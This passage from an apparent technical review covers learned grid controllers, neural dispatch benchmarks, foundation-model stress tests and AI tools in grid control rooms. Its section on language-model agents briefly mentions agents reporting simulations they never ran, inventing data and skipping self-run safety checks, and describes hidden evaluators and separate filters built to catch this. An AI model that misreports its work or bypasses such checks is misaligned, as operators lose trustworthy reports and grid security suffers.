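The right-hand side is negative whenever either frequency deviates, provided that each $r_i$ has the same sign as $\omega_i$. That means the controller must cut generation when the frequency is high and add it when the frequency is low. An engineer can build this condition into a neural network by adding up ReLUs with positive weights for high frequencies and mirror images of them for low ones. Training can then choose any such weights without losing stability. Albustami and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Cui, Jiang and Zhang that used a Lyapunov design of this kind for frequency control, with good results on a 39-bus grid.

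The cancellation needs a lossless line, because resistance adds a term that has the same sign at both ends and that no stored energy in the line can cancel. The result also holds only near the rest point, because the energy has a minimum there only if $\delta^*$ is below 90 degrees. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) also obtains a local guarantee. It requires the grid's stored energy to grow no faster than the controller and disturbances supply it. Albustami and colleagues add that most designs of this kind remove the buses without generators from the model. This also removes the voltages at those buses, so such a proof cannot cover voltage limits.

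The two-area proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously. Suppose instead that it acts in steps, and that without control 90 per cent of a frequency deviation $x$ remains after each step. With a control gain $b$, the deviation becomes $(0.9-b)x$, which shrinks only if $b$ is below 1.9. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) studies neural controllers that act in steps on microgrids, which are small grids that can run on their own. It separates the neurons' nonlinear functions from the weights and assumes only that each function's output lies between two straight lines, a property called a sector bound. This gives a condition on the weights that guarantees stability, and training must satisfy it. A controller can fail the condition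 and still be stable, because the condition covers every function between the two lines.

These controllers need no solver at run time, so they are fast enough for frequency control. They guarantee that the grid returns to equilibrium, but it can break its limits on the way. The Lyapunov function $V$ can fall steadily while the frequency drops to 49 Hz and back, and protection may disconnect customers before the frequency recovers. Some of the research that Albustami and colleagues review therefore combines Lyapunov conditions with barriers.

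### SAGEflex and a thousand home devices

Thomas Morstyn's SAGEflex project at Oxford aimed to add the safety guarantees missing from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act together. The controllers would coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. The team planned to write safety specifications, assemble test problems and build a software platform that would support ARIA's gatekeeper, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, which dates the project from February 2025 to May 2026.

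*ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, lists two key outputs, neither of which is a gatekeeper. One is a study of data centres that support grid frequency by varying the power limits on their processors. The other is a training method for home devices. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested this method on a simulated 123-bus local grid with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. The test did not include electric vehicles.

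Each device has its own neural network of 16 hidden neurons. The network uses only local information, such as the price, the outdoor temperature, the device's own state and the voltage at the home, and does not communicate with the others. The grid model is used only in training. A solver computes the AC power flow for all three phases, and the method calculates how each device's action changed any voltage violation. It then raises the penalty on violations until they shrink. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, a fifth to a third of the time the best competing method needed. On 31 days not used in training, the total cost was about 12 per cent below that of a simple rule that leaves batteries idle and runs generators at full power.

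Zhou and colleagues show one of those days in detail. The worst breach of the permitted voltage band was 0.0362 of nominal voltage when training ignored voltage and 0.0095 when it included the penalty. The penalty raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724, about 6 per cent. Because the penalty is a soft constraint, it cut the breach by roughly three quarters without eliminating it, and the method gives no bound on how large a breach could be on another day.

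A central filter would not fit this design well, because it would have to collect a thousand proposals before every step, and the method was designed to avoid that communication. A fixed local rule is more practical, since each device already measures its own voltage and could stop exporting power when the reading approaches the limit. The rule would need its own stability analysis, because the voltage can oscillate when hundreds of devices react to it at the same moment.

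### Whether filters make proofs about the network unnecessary

Filters are well suited to dispatch that changes every few minutes. A filter has to check only the current load, while a verifier must cover every load in the input domain. A filter can also use the current list of lines in service, whereas a proof for a fixed grid no longer applies when a line goes out for maintenance. If one AC power flow takes a tenth of a second, a filter running on a single processor can check one proposed dispatch against the loss of each of the 793-bus grid's 913 lines and transformers in about a minute and a half. Nobody has proved a learned dispatcher secure against all these losses over a whole input domain. The proposer can be of any size or kind, including a language model far too large for any verifier.

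Checking a dispatch, however, takes much less time than repairing it. Suppose the neural network and the check together take 1 second and a full security-constrained optimisation takes 60. If 5 per cent of proposals fail and need the full optimisation, the average time is 4 seconds, but the worst case is 61 seconds, longer than running the optimisation alone. Failures are also likely to cluster on days when many limits are tight and operators have the least time.

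If a verifier proves that the one-neuron dispatcher never exceeds its limit by more than 10 MW, the filter never has to move generator 1 by more than 10 MW to bring it back under that limit, and operators can keep that much flexibility available. If the bound is 2 MW, engineers can build a fixed margin into the dispatcher and omit the repair step.

When control acts over seconds, a check has so little time that it must use a crude model of the grid. Shamseldein's filter is fast because it treats the grid as one machine. Albustami and colleagues kept a detailed model, and their filter took longer to run than its time step. Protection trips a line within about a tenth of a second of a fault, before either kind of filter could do much. At that speed, a controller whose form guarantees stability has the advantage, because its stability is proved before it is switched on.

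Filters and proofs both depend on the grid model, but a filter can also use live data. Shamseldein's line check starts from measured flows, which reflect a line outage even if no one has detected it. But flow meters don't measure a line's rating, so if the dispatcher's training data and the filter both take ratings from the same database, a wrong entry affects both. A separately maintained model for the filter would catch some of these errors, but it would also raise false alarms when the two models disagree and the dispatcher's is right.

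## Simulation tests of learned dispatch and outage response

Simulators let researchers test controllers that no verifier can yet handle, on grids with thousands of buses and thousands of listed outages. A test can also cover every step between the load and the line flows, including any repair step. But it examines only a sample of cases, so, as with the audit of a filter's skipped outages, finding no violations doesn't rule them out. After 2,000 random cases without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a dispatcher that acts every five minutes, and so makes about 105,000 decisions a year, that rate would mean more than 150 insecure decisions a year.

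A simulation sample with no violations and a formal certificate both apply only to the grid as modeled, but testers can change the simulated grid and run the test again.

### Three large tests of learned dispatch

In the largest of the N-1 tests, Seonho Park and Pascal Van Hentenryck trained a system called PDL-SCOPF on grids of up to 6,515 buses. They first published the results in 2024, and *Optimization Learning* (2025), a review of neural networks that solve optimisation problems, describes them. Chehade and Zhu enforced a much shorter list of outages on a 300-bus grid in *Loop-OPF* (2026). Bhan, Yang and colleagues used the full AC equations on grids of up to 10,000 buses in *GridSFM* (2026), but only for intact grids.

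| | *Optimization Learning* | Chehade and Zhu | Bhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 6,515 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Outages enforced | 657 generators, 6,474 lines | 32 lines | None |
| Physics | DC | DC | AC |
| Cost above the optimum | 0.8% on average | Below 0.00001% | 0.57% after a solver's correction |
| Limits after an outage | Overloads cost money but are allowed | Met in all 2,000 test cases | Not tested |
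| Speed | 11,617 times faster than a conventional method | About half the iterations of the same algorithm untrained, on intact grids | 6.4 times fewer solver iterations |

The three speed figures measure different things. PDL-SCOPF's figure compares the time a neural network takes to produce an answer with the time a solver takes, and nothing checks the network's answer afterwards. GridSFM's figure includes the time a conventional solver takes to correct the network's output.

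### More than 7,000 outages with DC physics

Park and Van Hentenryck's neural network proposes a single dispatch, and a repair layer then makes total generation equal total load. For each generator outage, a short search finds how the remaining plants would replace the lost power. It looks for one signal $n$ between 0 and 1 that goes to every plant, whose output becomes

$$p_i'=\min(p_i+n\,\gamma_i R_i,\ \overline p_i).$$

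Here $R_i$ is the range between the plant's lowest and highest output, and $\gamma_i$ is a preset response factor. Suppose generator 1 on the three-bus grid trips while supplying 100 MW. If generator 2 has a range of 200 MW and $\gamma=1$, a signal of 0.5 raises its output from 80 to 180 MW, which balances the grid. Line outages require no search, because the DC approximation gives the new flows directly.

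The full problem for the 6,515-bus grid, a model of the French transmission system, has 130.7 million constraints. Gurobi ran out of memory while simplifying the larger problems, so the comparison uses a decomposition method that adds outages in stages. That method took 9,561 seconds on average and more than 25 hours in the worst case. The neural network took about 0.8 seconds on one processor and 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Training took just under three hours and needed no solved examples, which would have taken more than 26,000 hours of processor time to produce for this grid.

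Across five grids, the average cost gap ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent. After every generator outage in the tests, generation matched load to within a small tolerance. Line limits are soft, however, so the optimisation adds a penalty for each megawatt of overload, both in the intact grid and after an outage. The reported gap combines these penalties with fuel costs. If the penalty is high, a small gap means that overloads are small on average. The gap does not show how many of the 6,474 line outages would cause an overload, and the N-1 criterion does not allow overloads in return for a penalty.

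The 1,000 test cases came from the same random distribution as the training cases. Loads, fuel costs and maximum outputs varied around one base case, while the lines in service stayed the same. The network's inputs do not include which lines are in service, so its proposals would not account for a line out for maintenance.

The test also used the DC approximation both to produce dispatches and to check them, so it could not detect voltage problems. A tester could instead check each proposed dispatch with AC power flow, which would show how often a dispatch that is secure in the DC model breaks a voltage limit. At a tenth of a second per outage, checking all 7,131 outages would take about 12 minutes on one processor, or well under a minute on twenty. That is a reasonable amount of computing time for a research test.

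### An optimisation algorithm with two learned numbers

Chehade and Zhu's system repeats one step of the established primal-dual hybrid gradient method until the answer stops changing. The method assigns a penalty to each limit, raises the penalty while the dispatch breaks the limit, and lets it fall otherwise. It adjusts generator output in response to these penalties.

On the three-bus grid at a load of 180 MW, let $\nu$ be the price on the secure limit of 100 MW for generator 1, and let $\lambda$ be a price that rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little. One round of updates includes

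$$\nu\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \nu+\sigma(g_1-100)\bigr),\qquad g_1\leftarrow g_1-\tau\,(20+\lambda+\nu),$$

where 20 is generator 1's cost and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are step sizes. The updates can come to rest only when generator 1 is at 100 MW, $\lambda$ is $-50$ and $\nu$ is 30. This is the same £30 an hour that one more megawatt on line 1-2 would save. Whatever the step sizes, if the iteration converges it converges to the cheapest secure dispatch. Training can change only the speed, and in these tests it adjusted just two numbers per grid, which set the step sizes.

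In the security test, one dispatch had to meet the limits of the 300-bus grid both intact and in all 32 outages. Chehade and Zhu found that their system met every limit, to within a thousandth of a megawatt, in all 2,000 cases. Two conventional neural networks were secure in only 1.4 and 15.7 per cent of cases, with average worst overloads of 18.4 and 12.7 MW. A repair step made both secure in every case, but their dispatches then cost at least 0.39 per cent more than the optimum.

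The 32 outages were of the lines that carry the most power in the intact 411-branch grid, excluding lines whose loss would split the grid. On the three-bus grid, this rule would correctly pick line 1-3. On a larger grid, losing a line with moderate flow whose neighbors have little spare capacity can be more dangerous than losing a busier line, so a result for 32 outages falls well short of showing full N-1 security.

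A separate test covered outages that had not appeared in training, on grids of up to 9,241 buses. The system received the damaged grid as input and computed a new dispatch. The worst line overload averaged at most 1.6 per cent of the line's rating. Two neural networks that also received the new topology had average overloads of 2.5 to 17.6 per cent on the three congested grids. This test measures how well a system redispatches after a failure it knows about, not whether its earlier dispatch was secure against that failure.

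Training roughly halved the iterations needed on the three congested grids and made no visible difference on the uncongested one. On the 300-bus grid, the trained system took 2,048 iterations to reach its final accuracy. Each took between 1.5 and 2 milliseconds, for a total of more than three seconds. Conventional solvers typically handle an ordinary DC problem of that size in well under a second. Any advantage of the method would have to come on larger problems or on hardware that can process many cases at once.

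The comparisons on intact grids also had weak baselines. Chehade and Zhu kept the competing methods' settings from the 300-bus grid, so one of these methods, DeepOPF, had to set 1,445 generators on the 9,241-bus grid using hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The cost of its dispatch differed from the optimum by more than three billion per cent. A network of a sensible size would have done better, so this result shows little about how Loop-OPF compares with a well-designed method.

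### Learning what to give a conventional solver

In other designs, a conventional solver produces the final dispatch, and a neural network makes the solver's problem smaller or easier.

*Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Approximation for Security-Constrained DC-OPF* (2026) describes a neural network that adjusts the line ratings in an ordinary optimal power flow problem, so that the solution is nearly secure without any outage constraints. On the three-bus grid at 180 MW, lowering the rating of line 1-3 from 200 to 93.3 MW would have this effect. The flow on that line is $(180+g_1)/3$, so the lower rating would limit generator 1 to 100 MW. The right adjustment depends on the load, and the network has to learn that relationship. Average errors across three test grids were below 1.1 per cent.

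Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues (2026) combined AC physics with outages in *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning*. Their model uses the current state of the grid to predict which outages, and which limits after each outage, the solver needs to include. They prepared the training examples with the usual loop of solving, simulating outages and adding constraints, but added constraints only for serious violations.

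Their rule for what counts as serious departs from the N-1 criterion. For each outage, they combine the number of broken limits with the total, largest and average size of the violations into one score, and ignore the outage if the score is below a threshold. An operator can therefore trade some security for speed. They argue that operators can often tolerate small or temporary violations. Emergency ratings allow some of this, but they differ from line to line, and a line could exceed its own rating while the combined score stays below the threshold. The largest test grid had 118 buses, compared with 6,515 in the DC study.

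GridSFM, by Bhan and colleagues, is a foundation model, meaning it was trained on many grids so that others can adapt it to their own. Training on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses took about a week on eight graphics processors. Given a grid and its loads, the model sets each generator's output and voltage. On new operating conditions for those 54 grids, the cost error averaged 2.45 per cent. To adapt the model to an unfamiliar grid, the team solved 100 cases and retrained it for less than 80 minutes.

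The conventional solver Ipopt can start from the model's answer instead of a standard initial guess. This cut the iterations needed to solve 90 of 100 cases from 422 to 103 on a 2,000-bus synthetic model of Texas and from 295 to 87 on a 10,000-bus synthetic grid. But on a 6,470-bus grid, the iterations needed rose from 233 to 340, even after retraining. Without retraining, the model's answers on the 10,000-bus grid were such poor starting points that Ipopt solved none of the 100 cases.

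Ipopt needs a median of 26 iterations to confirm the optimum even when it starts there. It needs about 232 from the usual starting point and about 69 from GridSFM's, so a perfect prediction could make it no more than nine times faster. Bhan and colleagues note that the much larger speed-ups in other papers often compare a neural network solving a batch of problems with a solver handling them one at a time, and depend on how the papers count infeasible answers. By this reasoning, much of PDL-SCOPF's 11,617-fold speed-up might disappear if operators required similar confirmation that its answers are optimal.

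Many AC studies stop before that stage. *PowerModels-ACOPF-AI* (2026) describes a network that predicts generator settings and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its acknowledged limitations include no guarantee of feasible output, no contingency constraints and no timings against leading solvers under control-room conditions.

### Foundation models on grids that have changed

Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested three published foundation models outside their training conditions. GENCO solves the power flow equations, and LUMINA and GridSFM predict the cheapest AC dispatch. They compared each model with the DC approximation on the same cases, a sensible baseline because any grid engineer can compute it quickly without training data.

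| Model and grid | Change | Error as a multiple of the DC error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO retrained for the grid, 118 buses | A set of lines becomes 10 times longer | 0.13 | More than 2 |
| LUMINA, 118 buses | A set of lines becomes 6 times longer | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| LUMINA, 2,000 buses | Load rises to the largest that has a solution | 0.4 | 16 |
| LUMINA, new grid | Grid absent from training but similar in size and structure | 0.2 | 17 |

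Lengthening a line simulates wrong entries in the grid database or long connections between regions. LUMINA's inputs do not include a line's resistance, reactance or rating, so its output stays the same however long the line becomes. On the 118-bus grid, its output was already out of balance by 136 MW, and that mismatch stayed constant. An operator monitoring the mismatch would have had no warning that the dispatch was getting worse.

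Adding a line degraded GridSFM's settings more than removing one. On the 2,000-bus grid, Jolotia and Pareek added a short line that carried 90 per cent of its rating. When they solved the AC power flow for GridSFM's settings, the average breach of reactive power limits at the three generator buses nearest the new line rose from 23 to 482 per cent of the generators' reactive range. GridSFM's cost error, the measure that its developers report, stayed at 1.1 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (2026) argues more generally that predictions with large violations are of limited operational use, however closely they match the reference solution.

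The three-bus grid shows why new lines are hard. The DC approximation can describe the grid with a small matrix. If bus 3 is the reference and each line has weight 1, the intact grid and the grid with a second line between buses 1 and 2 are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\-2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing any line leaves the off-diagonal entry at $-1$ or raises it to 0. A model trained on outages is therefore trained only on grids with entries between $-1$ and 0, while a new line lowers the entry to $-2$. No weighted average of the training grids equals the new one, so the model must extrapolate. Jolotia and Pareek prove a general version of this result for the DC approximation and caution that it is only indicative for AC grids. Utilities regularly build new lines, but the software that generates training data for these models does not add any.

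The models also return dispatches for problems that have no solution. On the 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM did well up to the largest load that an AC dispatch could serve, with smaller errors than the DC approximation throughout. At a load 10 per cent higher, it still returned a dispatch every time, but the power flow calculation failed to converge for 40 per cent of these dispatches. A conventional solver would report a failure, but the model gives no warning.

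Similarity to the training grids did not reliably predict performance either. LUMINA's unfamiliar grid lay within its training range on all five measures that Jolotia and Pareek used, including the number of buses and the ratio of resistance to reactance. LUMINA's error on that grid was still 17 times that of the DC approximation, and the power flow converged for only 22 per cent of its answers. A check or run-time monitor that tests only whether a grid lies within the training range on such measures would therefore be a weak safeguard.

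### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Dispatch tests usually score one decision at a time, so they cannot show how early decisions limit later ones. RTE, the French transmission system operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to test longer sequences. Contestants submit a program that operates a simulated grid for days while demand changes. Most winners have used reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) notes that this method learns by trial and error, which is impossible on a physical grid, so the competitions use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator.

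The programs can redispatch generators or, at almost no cost, switch connections inside substations. Suppose generator 1 supplies all 180 MW on the three-bus grid, so line 1-2 carries 60 MW, and hot weather cuts that line's rating to 50 MW. Moving 15 MW of generation to generator 2 would remove the overload for £450 an hour. An operator could instead split bus 2 into two unconnected halves, with line 1-2 on one half and everything else on the other. Line 1-2 would then carry nothing, and line 1-3 would carry all 180 MW, within its 200 MW rating. But if line 1-3 then failed, generator 1 would have no route to the load.

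Large grids have an enormous number of such switching combinations, and conventional optimisation handles them poorly because each switch is an on-off choice. This makes switching a promising task for learning. A simulator can also penalise the risk in the example, but only if line 1-3 happens to fail while the bus is split.

The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), agents acted every five minutes over several days, and the organisers ranked them by their total score on 10 secret scenarios. The score rewarded better use of the lines, which the organisers argued would lower losses, slow the ageing of equipment and keep the grid flexible. The leading entrants all beat the simple baselines used to design the task, and reinforcement learning did best.

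*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the grid had 14 buses, 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. The winning team used double deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term score of each possible action. They first trained the network to imitate good examples so that it did not start from random behaviour. Ten scenarios are enough to rank contestants but not to establish reliability, because an agent that survived all ten could still fail in up to a quarter of similar scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence.

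The 2020 competition attracted more than 300 participants and used a much more complex grid than in 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Kelly, 2021) describes its two themes as uncertain renewable output and unexpected line disconnections. The winners were experienced reinforcement learning researchers who knew nothing about power grids and had previously won competitions on simulated walking. The organisers took this as a sign that Grid2Op had opened the problem to outsiders. Their win also suggests that the competition required little of the knowledge that operators use, such as which relay settings are unreliable or which plants respond slowly.

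Grid2Op solves nonlinear power flow, so its agents are tested on AC physics, unlike most learned N-1 dispatchers. However, it computes only a steady state every five minutes, so it cannot show generators losing synchronism or frequency crossing a limit between steps. It also applies one rule for disconnecting overloaded lines, whereas relays on a real grid have individual settings, which are sometimes wrong. Researchers can therefore use it to study overloads that develop over several steps, but not collapses that take seconds.

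The simple baselines were also easy to beat. Doing nothing, for example, is a useful reference for a game because it shows how long the grid would keep running without intervention. Beating the dispatch software that control rooms already use would be stronger evidence.

Later researchers added planning to learning. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) applies a method modelled on AlphaZero, the board-game program, which uses a neural network to guide a search through possible future moves. The search partly acts as a run-time filter, because the program simulates a switching action before taking it. If an agent plans with the same simulator that scores it, its model matches the test grid exactly, so its results will overstate how well it would do on a grid whose model is imperfect.

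The new tests still use the 14-bus grid of the first competition. They have 1,004 scenarios, each lasting 28 days in five-minute steps, with 10 per cent held out for evaluation. About a hundred held-out scenarios give a far better estimate of reliability than ten. Because they all use the same grid, though, they test how well an agent copes with new demand patterns but not with a new line or a different network.

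### Language models that run grid software

Researchers have also begun testing agents built on large language models. These agents read a request in ordinary language, choose and run a simulation program, and write a report, but do not compute a dispatch themselves. The physics is as accurate as the program they run, so the likely errors are in choosing what to simulate and interpreting the output.

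*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of work. An agent receives a grid, a set of permitted actions, access to simulation tools and a limited number of checks. A separate evaluator, hidden from the agent, recomputes the physics and scores the agent's report, so the agent cannot earn marks with a plausible account of simulations it never ran.

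In the pilot, agents search for dangerous pairs of simultaneous line outages on a 39-bus grid with DC physics. The pilot compared scripts with four language-model agents, three of them running on local computers. The grid has 46 lines and transformers, and an ordinary script can check all 1,035 pairs in moments. The pilot is a good test of whether an agent can follow an engineering procedure, but it does not test whether an agent finds anything that conventional software would miss. That question would be more interesting on a grid with thousands of lines, where nobody can check every combination.

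*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports the kind of mistake that such a benchmark should catch. It describes four language-model agents using optimisation programs built for large computers to work on three problems. On a problem with uncertain conditions, all four reached the correct solution in three rounds. On the outage analysis, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest rounds but missed a critical contingency.

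Losing the line between buses 15 and 16 left the optimisation with no feasible solution. Power engineers would recognise this as a possible blackout and rank it above any outage that only raises the cost of dispatch. The study suggests giving the agents more specific ranking criteria in their reference documents, and notes that testing a broader range of outages would have exposed the problem. A run-time filter would not have helped, because the agent's mistake was to omit an outage from a report, so there was no command to reject.

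## AI in control rooms and field trials

Grid operators already run learned models on live grids, mostly to inform people who make the decisions. At the end of 2026, machine learning is common in forecasting, and several control rooms use it for advice. A few systems act on their own within limits people set. None of the operators discussed here has reported closed-loop control of transmission dispatch, in which a learned model would read the state of the grid, choose generator outputs and send the instructions without human approval.

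| What the software may do | Example | Who has the last word | Where the published results come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Reserve model for Great Britain | Operators, who can change the level of risk | Contractor's projection |
| Advise | Outage review in California | Staff who review the requests | Vendor's account of the operator's figures |
| Advise | Switching suggestions at TenneT, Netherlands | Control-room operators | TenneT's own publications |
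| Act within a set range | Balancing in Switzerland | Software, with operators watching | Swissgrid's own description |
| Act within a set range | Data-centre throttling near London | Utility and data centre, through limits agreed beforehand | Trial partners, using simulated events |
| Control transmission dispatch | None reported | | |

### Forecasts and reserves

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, expects machine learning to improve its forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also covers real-time advice to operators. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reported in December that ERCOT and MIT have a newer planning project that applies machine learning to the connection of new plants and large loads. PJM, which runs the grid across parts of 13 eastern US states, concluded from its own experiments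 that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, told reporters in September 2026 that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand. Buying emergency power to cover the gap could cost up to $100,000 an hour, or $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Utility Dive reported that the utility is adopting a Google weather model, which it hopes will save millions of dollars a year.

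Operators also use forecasts to decide how much spare capacity to hold. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's transmission grid, commissioned a model that recommends a reserve level and shows operators the reasons for it. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, the contractor's own account, projects a potential saving of more than 300 MW of reserve in each half hour once the model goes live, worth millions of pounds a week when prices are high. That value is plausible, since saving 300 MW all week amounts to about 50,000 megawatt-hours, and £2 million a week would imply a price of roughly £40 per megawatt-hour.

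If the reserve model underestimates the risk on a windless evening, operators have 300 MW less to call on. Nobody can prove a weather forecast correct, but reserve models are easy to test because every half hour shows whether the reserve was enough. A model that aims to cover the shortfall in 99.7 per cent of half hours should fail in about 53 of the 17,520 half hours in a year, and one year of records would show whether the real number is closer to 50 or 100. A dispatcher's N-1 errors produce no such record, because they cause harm only when a line happens to fail.

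### Advice on switching

The Dutch and German operator TenneT has put one of the first AI-based advisory tools into a transmission control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe it in *GridOptions Tool*. It suggests changes to substation connections that relieve overloaded lines, either for the next day or for the coming hours. In a user study that included every operator who uses the tool, it scored well on nearly all measures of user experience. Such a study does not measure how much congestion the tool removed.

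*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, classifies GridOptions and similar tools as assistance, meaning that they supply context and recommendations but leave the action to the operator. A suggested switching action still needs a security check because it can relieve one line while leaving the grid exposed to the loss of another, as splitting bus 2 did in the three-bus example. IT Brief UK reported that TenneT also has software called ReFlow, which starts many security calculations in parallel using domestic and foreign network models.

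NESO surveyed topology optimisation, the general name for tools of this kind, and found partly developed versions in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the US. It considered the technology immature. Most of the tools do not use machine learning, which only a handful of operators had begun to add, and the tools remained in test environments or limited control-room support. The most mature methods were linear and dealt with active power, so, like the DC approximation, they do not capture how switching affects voltage.

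Under its Volta programme, NESO works with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab, on AI for dispatch decisions. The partnership dates from September 2025, according to Latief (2025) in *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*. A related NESO project, *AI First design discovery and prototyping*, lists Volta as support for control-room operators and aims to produce prototypes. The most ambitious idea, in the UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan*, is that Britain could train a model on real operating data to create the "world's most experienced control room operator". The plan describes current uses as forecasting, asset performance and planning.

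### Outage review in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses language-model agents every day. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western US, and in that role receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time a day. One agent writes a nightly report that flags unusual requests, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change.

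The figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO. He was reporting what CAISO staff told a panel that OATI convened in Montreal. The agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, or less than a second each. The 40 hours of human review work out at about three and a half minutes per request. The time saved is smaller than these two numbers suggest, because reviewers still make the decisions after the agents finish.

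Khuhro gives no figure for the problems the agents missed. Asked about missed events, the panel's speakers recommended comparing the agents with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence could weaken if reviewers learn to look only at flagged requests. An error that reviewers miss can also affect software that has no AI in it, because the list of lines in service is part of the world model behind every security check. If a reviewer overlooks a wrong entry, the next day's optimiser, filter or proof may rely on a line that is out for maintenance.

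Other language-model tools are at an earlier stage. Khuhro reported that EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, is still exploring whether AI can safely work with grid operational data and alarms. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that uses a power flow solver from the transmission operators 50Hertz and TenneT. The project's last planned stage is a tool that recommends switching actions in control rooms.

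### Evaluations at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US has a test control room where researchers can try such tools without affecting a live grid. In 2026 it announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate AI for operators there, AZoM reported. The scenarios include power shutoffs during wildfires, hurricanes, and cyber or physical attacks. The partners plan to use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines language models with explicit rules and knowledge of grid physics. The announcement includes no results.

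At the Montreal panel, PNNL's Alex Anderson said that language models contain a good deal of knowledge about power systems but invent data categories and sometimes fail to follow instructions. In PNNL's design, an agent therefore calls a conventional power flow solver. The agent looks for overloads and voltage violations, checks the reactive limits and settings of generators, and reruns the contingency analysis on any action it recommends.

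This last step resembles a run-time filter, except that the agent decides when to run it. A stricter design would put the check in separate software that the agent cannot skip. Anderson also stressed that the agents need fresh data to avoid wrong answers. An evaluation could test both points by giving operators the same simulated storm with and without the tool, corrupting some of the measurements, and counting the limits the operators break.

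### Automatic balancing in Switzerland

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, uses software called Optimizer to calculate how much control energy the grid needs, select the cheapest offers and activate them automatically. Power plants and other providers sell this energy to the operator to keep generation and demand in balance. Swissgrid (2026) states that operators keep an overview and regularly check the system. Optimizer comes closest to closed-loop control of the deployments described here, although it only adjusts the balance around a schedule that the market has already set.

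An automatic balancing tool has to consider grid security as well as price. If demand on the three-bus grid rises from 180 to 190 MW, a tool that simply picks the cheapest offer will raise generator 1 from 100 to 110 MW, which is insecure. Swissgrid's list of the Optimizer's functions covers cost, prediction and operator workload but not line limits, so a separate check presumably handles those limits.

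Engineers can use a learned tool safely without proving anything about it if ordinary software keeps its choices within a secure range. At a load of 180 MW, for example, the secure range for generator 1 is 80 to 100 MW. No choice in that range breaks a limit, and the worst costs £600 an hour more than the best. For a load $d$ between 100 and 200 MW, the range is $200-d$ megawatts wide, so it shrinks from 20 MW at a load of 180 MW to 5 MW at 195 MW and zero at 200 MW. The tool therefore has less choice as the grid approaches its limits, when fast decisions would be most useful.

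### Data centres that cut their own demand

Software can also adjust electricity demand. In December 2025, National Grid and the data-centre company Nebius tested software from Emerald AI on 96 Nvidia processors near London. Over five days, the partners sent more than 200 simulated grid events to the site in real time. Adshead reported in *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* that the software cut power use by up to 40 per cent while critical computing jobs ran normally. It responded to simulated demand spikes like those at half-time in football matches, held reductions for up to 10 hours, and cut the load by 30 per cent in 30 seconds during a simulated emergency.

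The trial reduced the power use of real hardware, but the emergencies were simulated. The results come from the partners themselves. National Grid announced them with Emerald AI, Nebius, Nvidia and EPRI, and reports that the fastest response cut demand by more than a third in under a minute. Even a perfect record on 200 independent events would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and these events all used one cluster. The test was also small. At about 1.4 kW per processor, the chips draw roughly 130 kW, so a 40 per cent cut is about 50 kW. The partners estimate that the technique could free more than 2 GW, which is roughly 40,000 times as much.

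Emerald AI leaves the decision to request a cut with the utility, its head of product, Mansi Shah, told Utility Dive. The two sides agree the terms in advance. The utility sets the largest cut, the shortest notice, the maximum duration and how often it may ask, and the data centre sets a floor that protects critical work. If $P_0$ is the current demand, $P_{\text{floor}}$ the floor and $r_{\max}$ the largest agreed cut, a permitted request $r$ satisfies

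$$r\le\min(r_{\max},\ P_0-P_{\text{floor}}).$$

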